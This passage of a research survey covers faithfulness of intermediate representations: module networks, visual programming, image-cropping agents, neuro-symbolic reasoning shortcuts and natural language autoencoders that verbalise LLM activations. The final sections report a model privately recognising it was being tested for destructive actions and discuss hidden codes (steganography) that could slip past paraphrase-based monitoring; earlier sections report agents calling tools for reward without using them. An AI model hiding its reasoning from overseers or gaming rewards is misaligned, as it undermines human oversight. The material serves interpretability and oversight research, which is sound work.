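| Graph-count, restricted word vectors | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, supervised pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

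Supervised pretraining improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy. Restricting the word vectors lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on its own, but by only 0.9 points when added to pretraining. On its own, the restriction also raised recall from 0.39 to 0.51 and lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29. The higher recall is consistent with `find` having previously skipped cars that weren't red. The evidence for this leak is indirect, because it comes from the effect of the restriction and from examples like the llamas.

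The best network reached about half of the maximum score and was 2.5 points less accurate than the one with the flexible count. The measured improvement depends on the scoring method. The score rose from 0.39 to 0.55 when averaged over individual module runs instead of examples, and from 0.25 to 0.62 when boxes that partly overlapped a correct one were not penalised. The best network ranked first under both methods. It was much more reliable for common objects, with an average score of 0.71 for find[dogs] and 0.05 for safety pins.

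In the text version, some networks also learned from heuristically generated programs for 4,000 training questions. For direct supervision, further heuristics labeled the numbers and dates that two of the modules should find.

| Text network | Answer F1 | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No program labels, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No program labels, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 |
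| Program labels | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Program labels, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Program labels and supervised outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

Removing the bypass made the modules more faithful but lowered answer quality by 2.7 points. Supervising outputs did not lower answer quality, and it also improved modules that had no labels, such as find and filter. The evidence on missing modules is weaker. Subramanian and colleagues describe the score of 8.4 without the sorting and comparison modules as a deterioration (lower is better). It is worse than the supervised network's 6.5 but better than the 11.2 of the network trained with program labels alone.

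Results were mixed on whether more faithful modules are easier to recombine, as they should be in principle. On three tests with new kinds of image programs, the least faithful network tended to do best. In the text version, the researchers trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the module outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. Berlot-Attwell describes a network whose modules apparently worked only in familiar arrangements. After training on one set of question templates, it did badly on new combinations of the same operations, even with the correct programs.

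### Programs written by language models

Newer systems can avoid joint training. In *Visual Programming* (2022), the language model GPT-3 uses a few examples to write a program that calls existing vision models. ViperGPT, a similar system from 2023, writes its programs in Python. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) shows how ViperGPT might handle the question "How many black cats are in the image?" The program calls an object detector to find the cats, uses an image-text matching model to keep the black ones, and returns the number left.

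No shared loss can change what these modules do, but an overly flexible module can still make the program unimportant. One of ViperGPT's modules, BLIP-2, can answer questions about an image by itself. When Khandelwal and colleagues removed all the other modules, the system kept 95% of its performance on questions with free-form answers. When they removed BLIP-2 instead, it kept 84%, although this figure depends on using a language model to grade the answers. On one dataset, removing BLIP-2 reduced the score from 57.1 to 49.6 under the language model's grading, but from 37.2 to 7.7 under the dataset's own measure.

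The program itself can also be wrong. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined 100 programs that had given correct answers and found that 33% were incorrect. If training rewards a language model for correct answers, it rewards these programs too. The researchers therefore had a language model write descriptions of test images, with expected answers, and an image generator draw the images. Choosing the program that passed the most tests reduced the number of incorrect programs that gave correct answers by 40%. Using the tests as the training reward also gave accuracy 1.3 points higher on average than rewarding correct answers.

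Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, brought joint training back. A language model writes the program, and the vision modules then learn from final answers only. To make this possible, the method passes on probabilities where the program would normally store a single answer. For "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?", let a be the probability that the laptop is plastic and b the probability that the chair is. The probability of "yes" is

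P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Training raised accuracy on NLVR2 from 73.6% to 81.2%. In the laptop example, it correctly raised a from 0.30 to 0.99. But the same formula can also teach the module something false. Suppose the chair is wooden and b, the module's probability that it is plastic, is 0.10. With a at 0.30, the derivative of P is 0.9 with respect to a and 0.7 with respect to b, so a correct final "yes" pushes the module towards calling the wooden chair plastic almost as strongly as it corrects the laptop.

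The training schedule probably limits this because it begins with programs that call only one vision module, where the final answer labels that module's output much more directly. Wan and colleagues also checked 100 examples from each of three datasets by hand and found that errors caused by vision modules fell by 6, 7 and 24 percentage points. But they looked for the causes of wrong answers and did not score the intermediate outputs behind correct ones, where Subramanian and colleagues had found the problem.

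### Agents that crop images

In other recent systems, a single model decides when to call an image tool and then uses the result. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large photographs. The agents can crop the photograph to look at a detail. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that showed the object in question.

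*FaithEyes* (2026) attributes such behaviour to a bonus that many training methods give whenever a correct answer comes with a tool call, whether or not the tool's output helped. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a similar problem in text, where search agents rewarded only for final answers often reason unfaithfully even when their answers are correct.

Hou and colleagues added a reward for each tool output that contained useful evidence, as judged by another model that received the question and the output but not the agent's reasoning. Their agent and DeepEyes both answered 84.8% of questions correctly, but their agent did so with a relevant crop on 68.0% of all questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. When they rewarded only correct answers, their agent increasingly reasoned in text without tools.

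However, a relevant crop doesn't necessarily affect the answer. When the researchers masked, replaced or removed the crops, the final answer changed in only 8–10% of cases for their agent and 1–6% for the other two. The agents still had the full photograph, so the crop was never their only source of evidence.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, reached a similar result with two agents that write code to process images. Of the problems the agents solved with tools, 93.2% for one agent and 96.0% for the other were also solvable without them, either by the same agent with its tools disabled or by a separately trained text-only reasoner. For one agent, DeepEyesV2, the researchers also kept the tool call in the record but deleted its result. On questions about real-world scenes, this left the correctness of its answer unchanged from the normal run in 90.0% of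 cases. When they kept the result and deleted the call, the figure was 82.8%, about the same as with no tools.

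## Learned perception feeding a fixed logical program

In the question-answering networks, a flexible later module could take over an earlier module's work. Designers can prevent this by writing the later module by hand. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network names what is in the input, and a fixed logical program derives the answer from those names, using rules such as traffic law or arithmetic. Training changes only the network, but the names can still acquire the wrong meaning. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this failure, known as a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives correct answers that obey the rules but derives them from the wrong concepts.

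### Training a network through fixed rules

One of their examples is a car that must stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. The network estimates the probability of each concept. DeepProbLog, perhaps the best-known system of this kind, then finds the probability of an answer y by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c with b(c) = y

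Here x is the image, c is a combination of concepts and b is the program. If the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.92. The formula is differentiable, so developers can train the network on correct actions alone. They usually do, because labelling the concepts in every image is expensive.

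As with the plastic laptop and the wooden chair, a correct final answer can reinforce a wrong concept. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, but the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.6 and "pedestrian" only 0.3. Training on the label "stop" then pushes up the probability of "red light" more strongly (a derivative of 0.7) than that of "pedestrian" (0.4).

Other systems apply the rules differently. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. The semantic loss penalizes a network for breaking the rules. In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, one network predicts both the concepts and the answer, and the penalty applies when the two are inconsistent. After training, the network produces the answer directly, so it can bypass the concepts. A network that predicts its concepts with certainty can still take the same shortcuts in all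 of these systems.

### Relabellings that keep every answer correct

Let c be the concepts that are really in an image and a(c) the concepts that the network reports. The network has taken a reasoning shortcut if a changes at least one combination and yet

b(a(c)) = b(c)

for every combination c in the training data. In the general relabelling argument, the receiver learned to reverse the sender's code. A fixed program cannot do that, so most relabellings now produce wrong answers, and training removes them. The ones that survive confuse only things that the rules treat alike, as in the driving example:

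| In the image | Correct report | Exchanged report | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

The exchange is one of many possibilities. Three combinations mean "stop", and for each one, the network could report any of the three. This makes 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 readings that give perfect answers, but only one is right. Another reports a red light whenever the car should stop, so its concepts carry no more information than the answer. More images would not help, because all 27 readings would still fit training data that included all four rows of the table many times. In general, if M combinations lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of readings by M to the power M, if all combinations occur in the data and the network can learn any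 mapping.

### Counting the readings that fit

Training data can settle the meaning of a concept only if it contains the right examples. Suppose a network has to learn the digits from 0 to 3, and its only training example is an image of a 1 beside an image of a 2, labelled with their sum, 3. Four readings fit that label: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. Only 1 and 2 is correct. A second example, a pair of 1s labelled 2, rules out the other three if the network reads each image separately and gives every 1 the same value. That value must then be 1, so the other image in the first pair must be a 2.

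The network must read each image separately here, because one that processed both together could read the two 1s as 0 and 2. Marconato and colleagues show how much this matters using a task whose label records whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads the pair as a whole has 15 possible shortcuts, while one that reads each digit separately, and in the same way, has only one, which swaps 0 and 1.

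MNIST-EvenOdd, a common benchmark, applies the same idea to handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Every training pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones, and the label is their sum. The even pairs are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the network reads 0 as t, it must read 6 as 6 − t to get the first sum right. The other sums then require it to read 4 as 4 + t, 8 as 8 − t and 2 as 2 + t. All five values are digits when t is a whole number from 0 to 5, which gives six readings. The odd pairs also allow six, so there are 36 combined readings, of which one is correct and 35 are shortcuts.

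*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) reports the same number, found with a logic solver. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives 49 for this benchmark, but the equations above support 35.

Only one of the 35 shortcuts still uses all ten digits. It maps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and maps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. A network that learned this shortcut would get every training sum right while misreading every digit. Given a 0 and a 1, a combination that never occurs in training, it would answer 11 instead of 1.

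### Shortcuts as symmetries of the rules

Takemura and colleagues explain shortcuts as symmetries, which are ways of renaming concepts that leave every rule satisfied. The simplest symmetry swaps two concepts, such as the red light and the pedestrian. They prove that if the rules allow only one reading that uses each name exactly once, no swap can turn a valid reading into another valid one. But ruling out swaps does not guarantee that only one such reading is valid. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each number be one more than the number before it, with 0 following 2. The readings 0, 1, 2; 1, 2, 0; and 2, 0, 1 all satisfy these rules. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but each valid reading can still be turned into another by adding one to every digit, with 2 becoming 0.

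The type of symmetry determines how many concept labels designers need. In this example, labelling one image is enough, because its value determines the other two. In another of the paper's examples, four images show 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and the second and third to do the same. Eight one-to-one assignments of numbers to images satisfy these rules. Labelling the second image determines the third but not the order of the first and fourth, because no rule connects the two pairs, so designers need a second label.

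Some benchmarks have symmetries that no amount of task data can remove. In Kand-Logic, each example consists of three images with three coloured shapes in each. The label is positive if all three images have the same pattern of shapes (all alike, two alike or all different) or the same pattern of colours. Because the rule doesn't depend on any particular shape or colour, a network could rename the three shapes in 6 ways and the three colours in 6 ways without changing any label. At least 36 readings therefore fit every possible example, so the labels alone can't teach a network which shapes are squares and which are circles.

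Takemura and colleagues counted shortcuts in eight benchmarks, stopping at 10,000. They also tested a simple repair that fixes the meaning of one network output at a time until only the intended reading fits. Their results for five of the benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that use every name exactly once | Outputs fixed in the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (digits 0 to 4) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
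| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kand-Logic, simplified | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (real driving) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving) | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Repair failed |

The repair had to fix all 21 concepts in BDD-OIA. But the researchers represented the driving and Kand-Logic tasks with only a handful of made-up examples, and a full training set could rule out more readings. The repair may also make more fixes than necessary.

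Each of these checks took about half a second or less, but no known method is fast for every set of rules. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows any shortcut is coNP-complete. This makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and counting the shortcuts is even harder.

### Concept accuracy and answer accuracy

Experiments show that networks do learn the shortcuts that the count identified as possible. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of both concepts and answers. One method in the table has no labelled concepts and searches for concept values that satisfy the rules and agree with the network's current guesses. The other two also have one labelled example of each concept, which they use as a prototype (explained below). Visual Sudoku consists of 4 × 4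 boards of handwritten digits, labelled as valid or invalid.

| Benchmark | Method | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, new pairs | Search without labelled concepts | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| | Prototypes and semantic loss | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| | Prototypes and search | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| Visual Sudoku | Search without labelled concepts | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| | Prototypes and semantic loss | 98.8% | 91.2% |
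| | Prototypes and search | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Kand-Logic | Prototypes and semantic loss | 91.5% | 83.8% |
| | Prototypes and search | 90.3% | 81.6% |

Without labelled concepts, the Sudoku system judged three quarters of the boards correctly but misread two thirds of the digits, which is typical of a shortcut. A valid board stays valid under any renaming of its four digits, and a random renaming leaves one digit in four correct on average. The system's digit accuracy of 31.8% is not far above that.

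On MNIST-EvenOdd the answers were wrong too, because the test pairs combined an even digit with an odd one, and the shortcuts that work for the training pairs fail on these. Answer accuracy can therefore reveal a shortcut only if the test includes cases where the shortcut gives wrong answers.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested several other systems without labelled concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the systems read between 3% and 13% of digits correctly, about the same as random guessing. On Kand-Logic, they identified 35–39% of shapes and colours, where guessing among three options would give 33%.

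The results for real driving are harder to interpret. BDD-OIA contains about 22,500 dashboard-camera images, with labels for four actions and 21 possible reasons for them. Marconato and colleagues report that systems can choose actions accurately on this benchmark while confusing pedestrians with red lights. Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured a concept F1 score of only 8% for DeepProbLog. Shortcuts may not be the only cause of the low score. Some concepts are very rare, and the labels record only the reasons for an action. If pedestrians cross in front of a car that is waiting at a red light, the image may have no "pedestrian" label, and a network that correctly detected them would lose points.

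### Reusing the concepts in a new task

A shortcut does no harm if people need only correct answers on familiar data, but it can cause errors when they reuse the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the driving network into an ambulance, whose rules allow it to pass red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road, even though the new rules are correct and the network has not changed since it drove the car perfectly. The mixed pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd test the same weakness in a harmless setting.

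Explanations and safety proofs also depend on concepts being named correctly. If the "red light" concept responds to pedestrians, the car would stop for a pedestrian and report a red light as the reason. Engineers can use formal methods to prove that a car always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is active. If that concept responds to red lights, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians.

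### Labelled concepts and additional tasks

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labelling two digits should be enough. If the network classifies 4 correctly, then t is 0 and all the even digits are correct. Labelling 9 does the same for the odd digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this by labelling every 4 and every 9 in the training data, but the digit F1 score was still only 1% for DeepProbLog, 22% for the semantic loss and 12% for Logic Tensor Networks. When they added an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often, the scores rose to 96%, 31% and 98%, respectively.

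Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem about networks that fit the task perfectly. If no shortcuts with definite concept values remain, any such network must have the right concepts, at least in systems such as DeepProbLog. But training may not reach a perfect fit, so removing those shortcuts does not guarantee that a network will learn the right concepts.

Designers can also add more specific rules, such as one saying that a red light and a green light never appear together. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights will then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light, so training can correct it. This works only if the training images include such scenes and someone knows which rule to add. Designers don't have this option for sums of digits, because the rule of addition is already complete.

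Another option is to train the network on several tasks that share concepts. In the example with images of a 1 and a 2, the sum alone allowed four readings. Adding the product, 2, to the label leaves two readings, 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. Adding instead that the second digit is larger leaves 0 and 3 or 1 and 2. All three labels together leave only the right reading. The sum and product still permit a shortcut in Marconato and colleagues' own example, where one pair of images shows 4 and 5 and another shows 3 and 2, because swapping the digits within a pair changes neither label. The paper nevertheless presents the two labels as sufficient there.

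Training the network to rebuild each image from its concepts helps less. It discourages the network from giving two different digits the same name, but not from exchanging names one-to-one, because such an exchange loses no information. On MNIST-EvenOdd, this remedy alone gave digit F1 scores of 1–7%. People can correct a one-to-one exchange afterwards by comparing the network's outputs with a few labelled examples and renaming them, but renaming cannot separate two concepts that the network has merged.

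### Prototypes

Ordinary concept labels affect training only through the images that have them. On all other images, the network is free to follow the task loss towards a shortcut. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried to make a few labelled examples influence every image. Their network turns each image into a vector z. The prototype of a concept, m_c, is the average vector of its labelled examples, and the probability of concept c depends on how close z is to each prototype:

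p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_k‖²), summed over all competing concepts k

With one labelled image per digit, digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 8% to 97% for DeepProbLog and from 13% to 95% for Logic Tensor Networks. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's accuracy on shapes and colours rose from 39% to 94%.

These results depend on every concept having an example. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no example, and to 42% when two had none. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that one example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every image. The proof assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for street scenes.

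The method is also less stable than their results suggest. They measured 98% digit accuracy with prototypes and the semantic loss, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Galván-López and colleagues measured 85% for the same combination, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and attribute the spread to runs that collapsed into shortcuts. The method Galván-López and colleagues developed keeps a stock of concept assignments that satisfy the rules, gives more weight to those that resemble the prototypes, and trains the network towards them. It was more accurate and varied less on MNIST-EvenOdd, but the methods performed about equally on the other two benchmarks.

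On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled the concepts in 126 images. Prototypes raised the concept F1 score from 8% to 16%, but the standard deviations were 13 and 15 points, so even this small improvement is uncertain. They also trained an ordinary DeepProbLog system on the same labelled images plus varying numbers of images with only action labels. The more of these it trained on, the worse its concepts became, while the prototype system's concepts deteriorated much less. Training on the task evidently degraded concepts that the ordinary system could otherwise have learned from the labelled images.

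### Reporting uncertainty about the concepts

If designers cannot remove a shortcut, they can try to make the network express uncertainty about the concepts it affects. Most networks don't do this, partly because they treat concepts as independent. In the earlier task, where the label records whether two binary digits differ, the label for an image of a 1 followed by a 0 fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that reflected this ambiguity would give each reading a probability of 50%. The closest a network with independent concepts can get is to give each digit a 50% chance of being 1. But that also assigns 25% each to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the probability of the correct label drops to 50%. The network scores better by putting all its probability on one of the two readings that fit.

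Marconato and colleagues describe two methods that avoid this problem. A 2024 method, bears, trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for using different concepts. One network might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. All of them produce the right action, but their averaged prediction has low confidence on those two concepts and high confidence on green lights. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. Its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as that of bears.

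Neither method identifies the right reading, but both show which concepts to label. Choosing those concepts by bears' uncertainty worked better than choosing them by an ordinary network's confidence. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Pretrained models without joint training

Designers can also take the concepts from a pretrained model and keep that model frozen, as ViperGPT does with its vision modules. Training on the task then cannot change what the concepts mean, for example by making "red light" stand for pedestrians. A fixed program also avoids the weakness of the label-free concept models, because it cannot learn to exploit extra information in the model's graded scores. The pretrained model's own errors remain. Marconato and colleagues discuss using such models to label concepts for training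 and warn that the models can misidentify even basic concepts.

Pretraining protects the concepts less if joint training follows. Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained networks on the same labelled images they used for prototypes, plus more than 150 altered copies, and then trained them on the task. Concept accuracy was 90–92% on Kand-Logic, almost as good as with prototypes, but only 33–64% on MNIST-EvenOdd, where prototypes reached 95–98%.

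## Two language models trained to describe and rebuild internal states

Pretrained vision models can supply named concepts because people have described millions of pictures in words. No such descriptions exist for the internal states of a language model. As the model processes a text, each layer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and nobody knows in advance what a given activation contains. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a way to put activations into words by training two language models together. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the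 activation from that description alone. The pair converts an input and then rebuilds it, as CycleGAN does, but the intermediate form is a few paragraphs of English instead of a map.

The system exists to produce descriptions that safety researchers can read to find out what a model has not put into its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether the company's model Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. In 16% of cases, the descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised that it was being tested, although it never wrote this in its answers. Findings like this are useful only if the words in the descriptions have their ordinary meaning.

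### How the two models train

Anthropic starts with three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation replaces one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its last internal state into an estimate of the original activation.

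Let h be an activation, scaled to length 1, z a description that the verbalizer writes, and AR(z) the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. The two models train to minimise

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E is an average over activations and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

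Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing h̄.

This loss does not require the verbalizer to write in English, or even in readable text. It would be just as low if the verbalizer wrote in a private code that the reconstructor learned to decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point this out and take two measures against it.

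Both models start with supervised training. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts that broke off at a random point and asked it to summarize the features a language model would use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the point where the text broke off, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude never received the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text.

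The other measure is a penalty during joint training for moving away from a reference model. It has the form

β · E[log p(z|h) − log p₀(z|h)]

where p is the verbalizer's current probability for a description, p₀ is the reference model's and β is a weight. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained their own systems on the openly available model Qwen3-8B with β = 0.01 and used the verbalizer from the start of the run as the reference. A garbled description has a very low p₀, so a verbalizer that often writes one pays a large penalty. Unlike the translation agents' fluency term, the penalty also discourages changes of meaning, because the reference verbalizer receives the activation as well as the text. By the same logic it protects any errors that the verbalizer learned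 at the start.

In each step of joint training, the verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor takes an ordinary gradient step towards rebuilding the activation from them. The verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on −‖h − AR(z)‖². For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, which is related to the score-function gradient and compares each description's reward with those of other descriptions of the same activation. No gradient passes through the text, and each update holds the other model fixed. The two models still adapt to each other over thousands of steps, as the translation agents did.

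### What happened to the text

After the supervised start, FVE was typically about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while FVE continued to rise, so the loss alone does not keep the interface readable.

With the supervised start, the descriptions stayed in English and in the style of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs under topic headings. They also became more informative. The researchers tested systems for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, and scores rose over training on all five, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

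Writing quality, however, declined steadily. This did not surprise the researchers, because nothing rewarded good writing. Part of the decline may come from a logarithm they applied to the verbalizer's reward. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the target model's activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse"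 and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

In another case, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number. That edit didn't mention the desired answer, so the effect cannot come from inserting the answer into the description. At least for these words, the reconstructor used something close to their ordinary meaning.

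More training does not always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing ran joint training for 500 steps and tracked several measures of usefulness. All of them improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about how the model had solved a mathematics problem and the period in which a passage of prose was written. They suggest that the verbalizer dropped such information to make room for details that helped the reconstructor more.

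### Testing for a hidden code

Readable text can still contain hidden information. If a description has 50 places where either of two synonyms would fit, the choices can carry 50 bits, enough to distinguish about 10¹⁵ activations. Rewriting the description would scramble these choices, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions without changing their meaning, gave them to the reconstructor and measured how far FVE fell. A large drop would suggest that the reconstructor had relied on something other than the meaning.

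Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points and translating it into French caused only small drops in FVE, and these drops did not grow over training. Removing contradictory claims and condensing the description to two or three sentences each lowered FVE substantially, and these effects may have grown late in training. But both edits also delete information, so the larger drops do not show that the text contained a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of steganography in their systems, though they think training would probably produce it eventually under enough optimization pressure.

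Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the test on a system Anthropic released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured what share of the reconstruction score remained after different changes to the description.

| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" | 85% |
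| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

This pattern suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on general meaning. Shuffling also destroys ordinary meaning, so the large loss it causes is not evidence of a private code.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how far paraphrasing a description shifted the rebuilt activation, as a percentage of the shift caused by substituting the description of a different conversation. The median was 2.1% for paraphrases and 15.2% for shuffled words. But 5% of the paraphrases caused a shift of more than 25%, although an automatic judge rated them equivalent, and a person reading the text could not tell which ones they were. The model that wrote the paraphrases was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it could have preserved habits of wording that all these models inherited from their original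 training. The test therefore does not rule out a code based on such habits.

The paraphrase test has a more basic limit. It can detect information hidden in the choice of words, but it can miss a change in what the statements stand for, because a paraphrase of a false statement is still false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a recipe for fish soup" whenever the text is about tax law, and the reconstructor has learned this association. A French translation would still mention fish soup, so the reconstructor might well recover the activation.

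### False descriptions that work almost as well

In August 2026, other researchers trained their own systems on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code, but changed the summaries Claude wrote for the initial supervised training. In the simplest experiment, every summary ended by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. That sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of joint training, about 12% of the run. It took up part of each description's 150-token limit and, because it never changed, gave the reconstructor no information about the activation. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps.

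False statements were much harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Another model then judged the trained systems' claims about 1,000 new texts. The researchers called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody could check whether it was true of the activation.

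| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Joint training made this system only slightly more truthful and made the normal one less truthful. A high FVE is therefore almost no assurance that the claims are true.

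The fall from 21% to 7.6% seems to contradict Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat over training. Part of the difference is in how the result is expressed, since a fall of almost two thirds in the share of plausible claims is a rise from only 79% to 92.4% in the share of implausible ones. The judge in the replication also scored nonsensical claims as zero, so worse writing alone could have lowered the result. The replication used a smaller model and only a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for that model.

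Model size may matter most. According to the researchers who ran the replication, Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen system's.

The researchers offer two explanations for the success of false descriptions. The first is that the reconstruction relies mostly on a small part of the description that is true. Claude nearly always quoted the final token correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and an activation depends heavily on the token at its own position. The descriptions usually have three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. In earlier experiments, removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two made little difference. A system trained on the last paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

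Bazzani and Mossing also found that a reconstructor can rebuild much of an internal state from quoted text alone. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. When they gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive positions, its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Verbatim quotations are readable and true, but an auditor can learn nothing from them that isn't already in the original text.

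The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts and medieval pottery for texts about grain, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the invention. This would be a loose form of relabelling. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the penalty for leaving the starting style may have helped to preserve the false claims.

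### Why one false claim costs so little

The loss measures how closely a rebuilt activation matches the original and does not test whether the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction therefore shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is correct.

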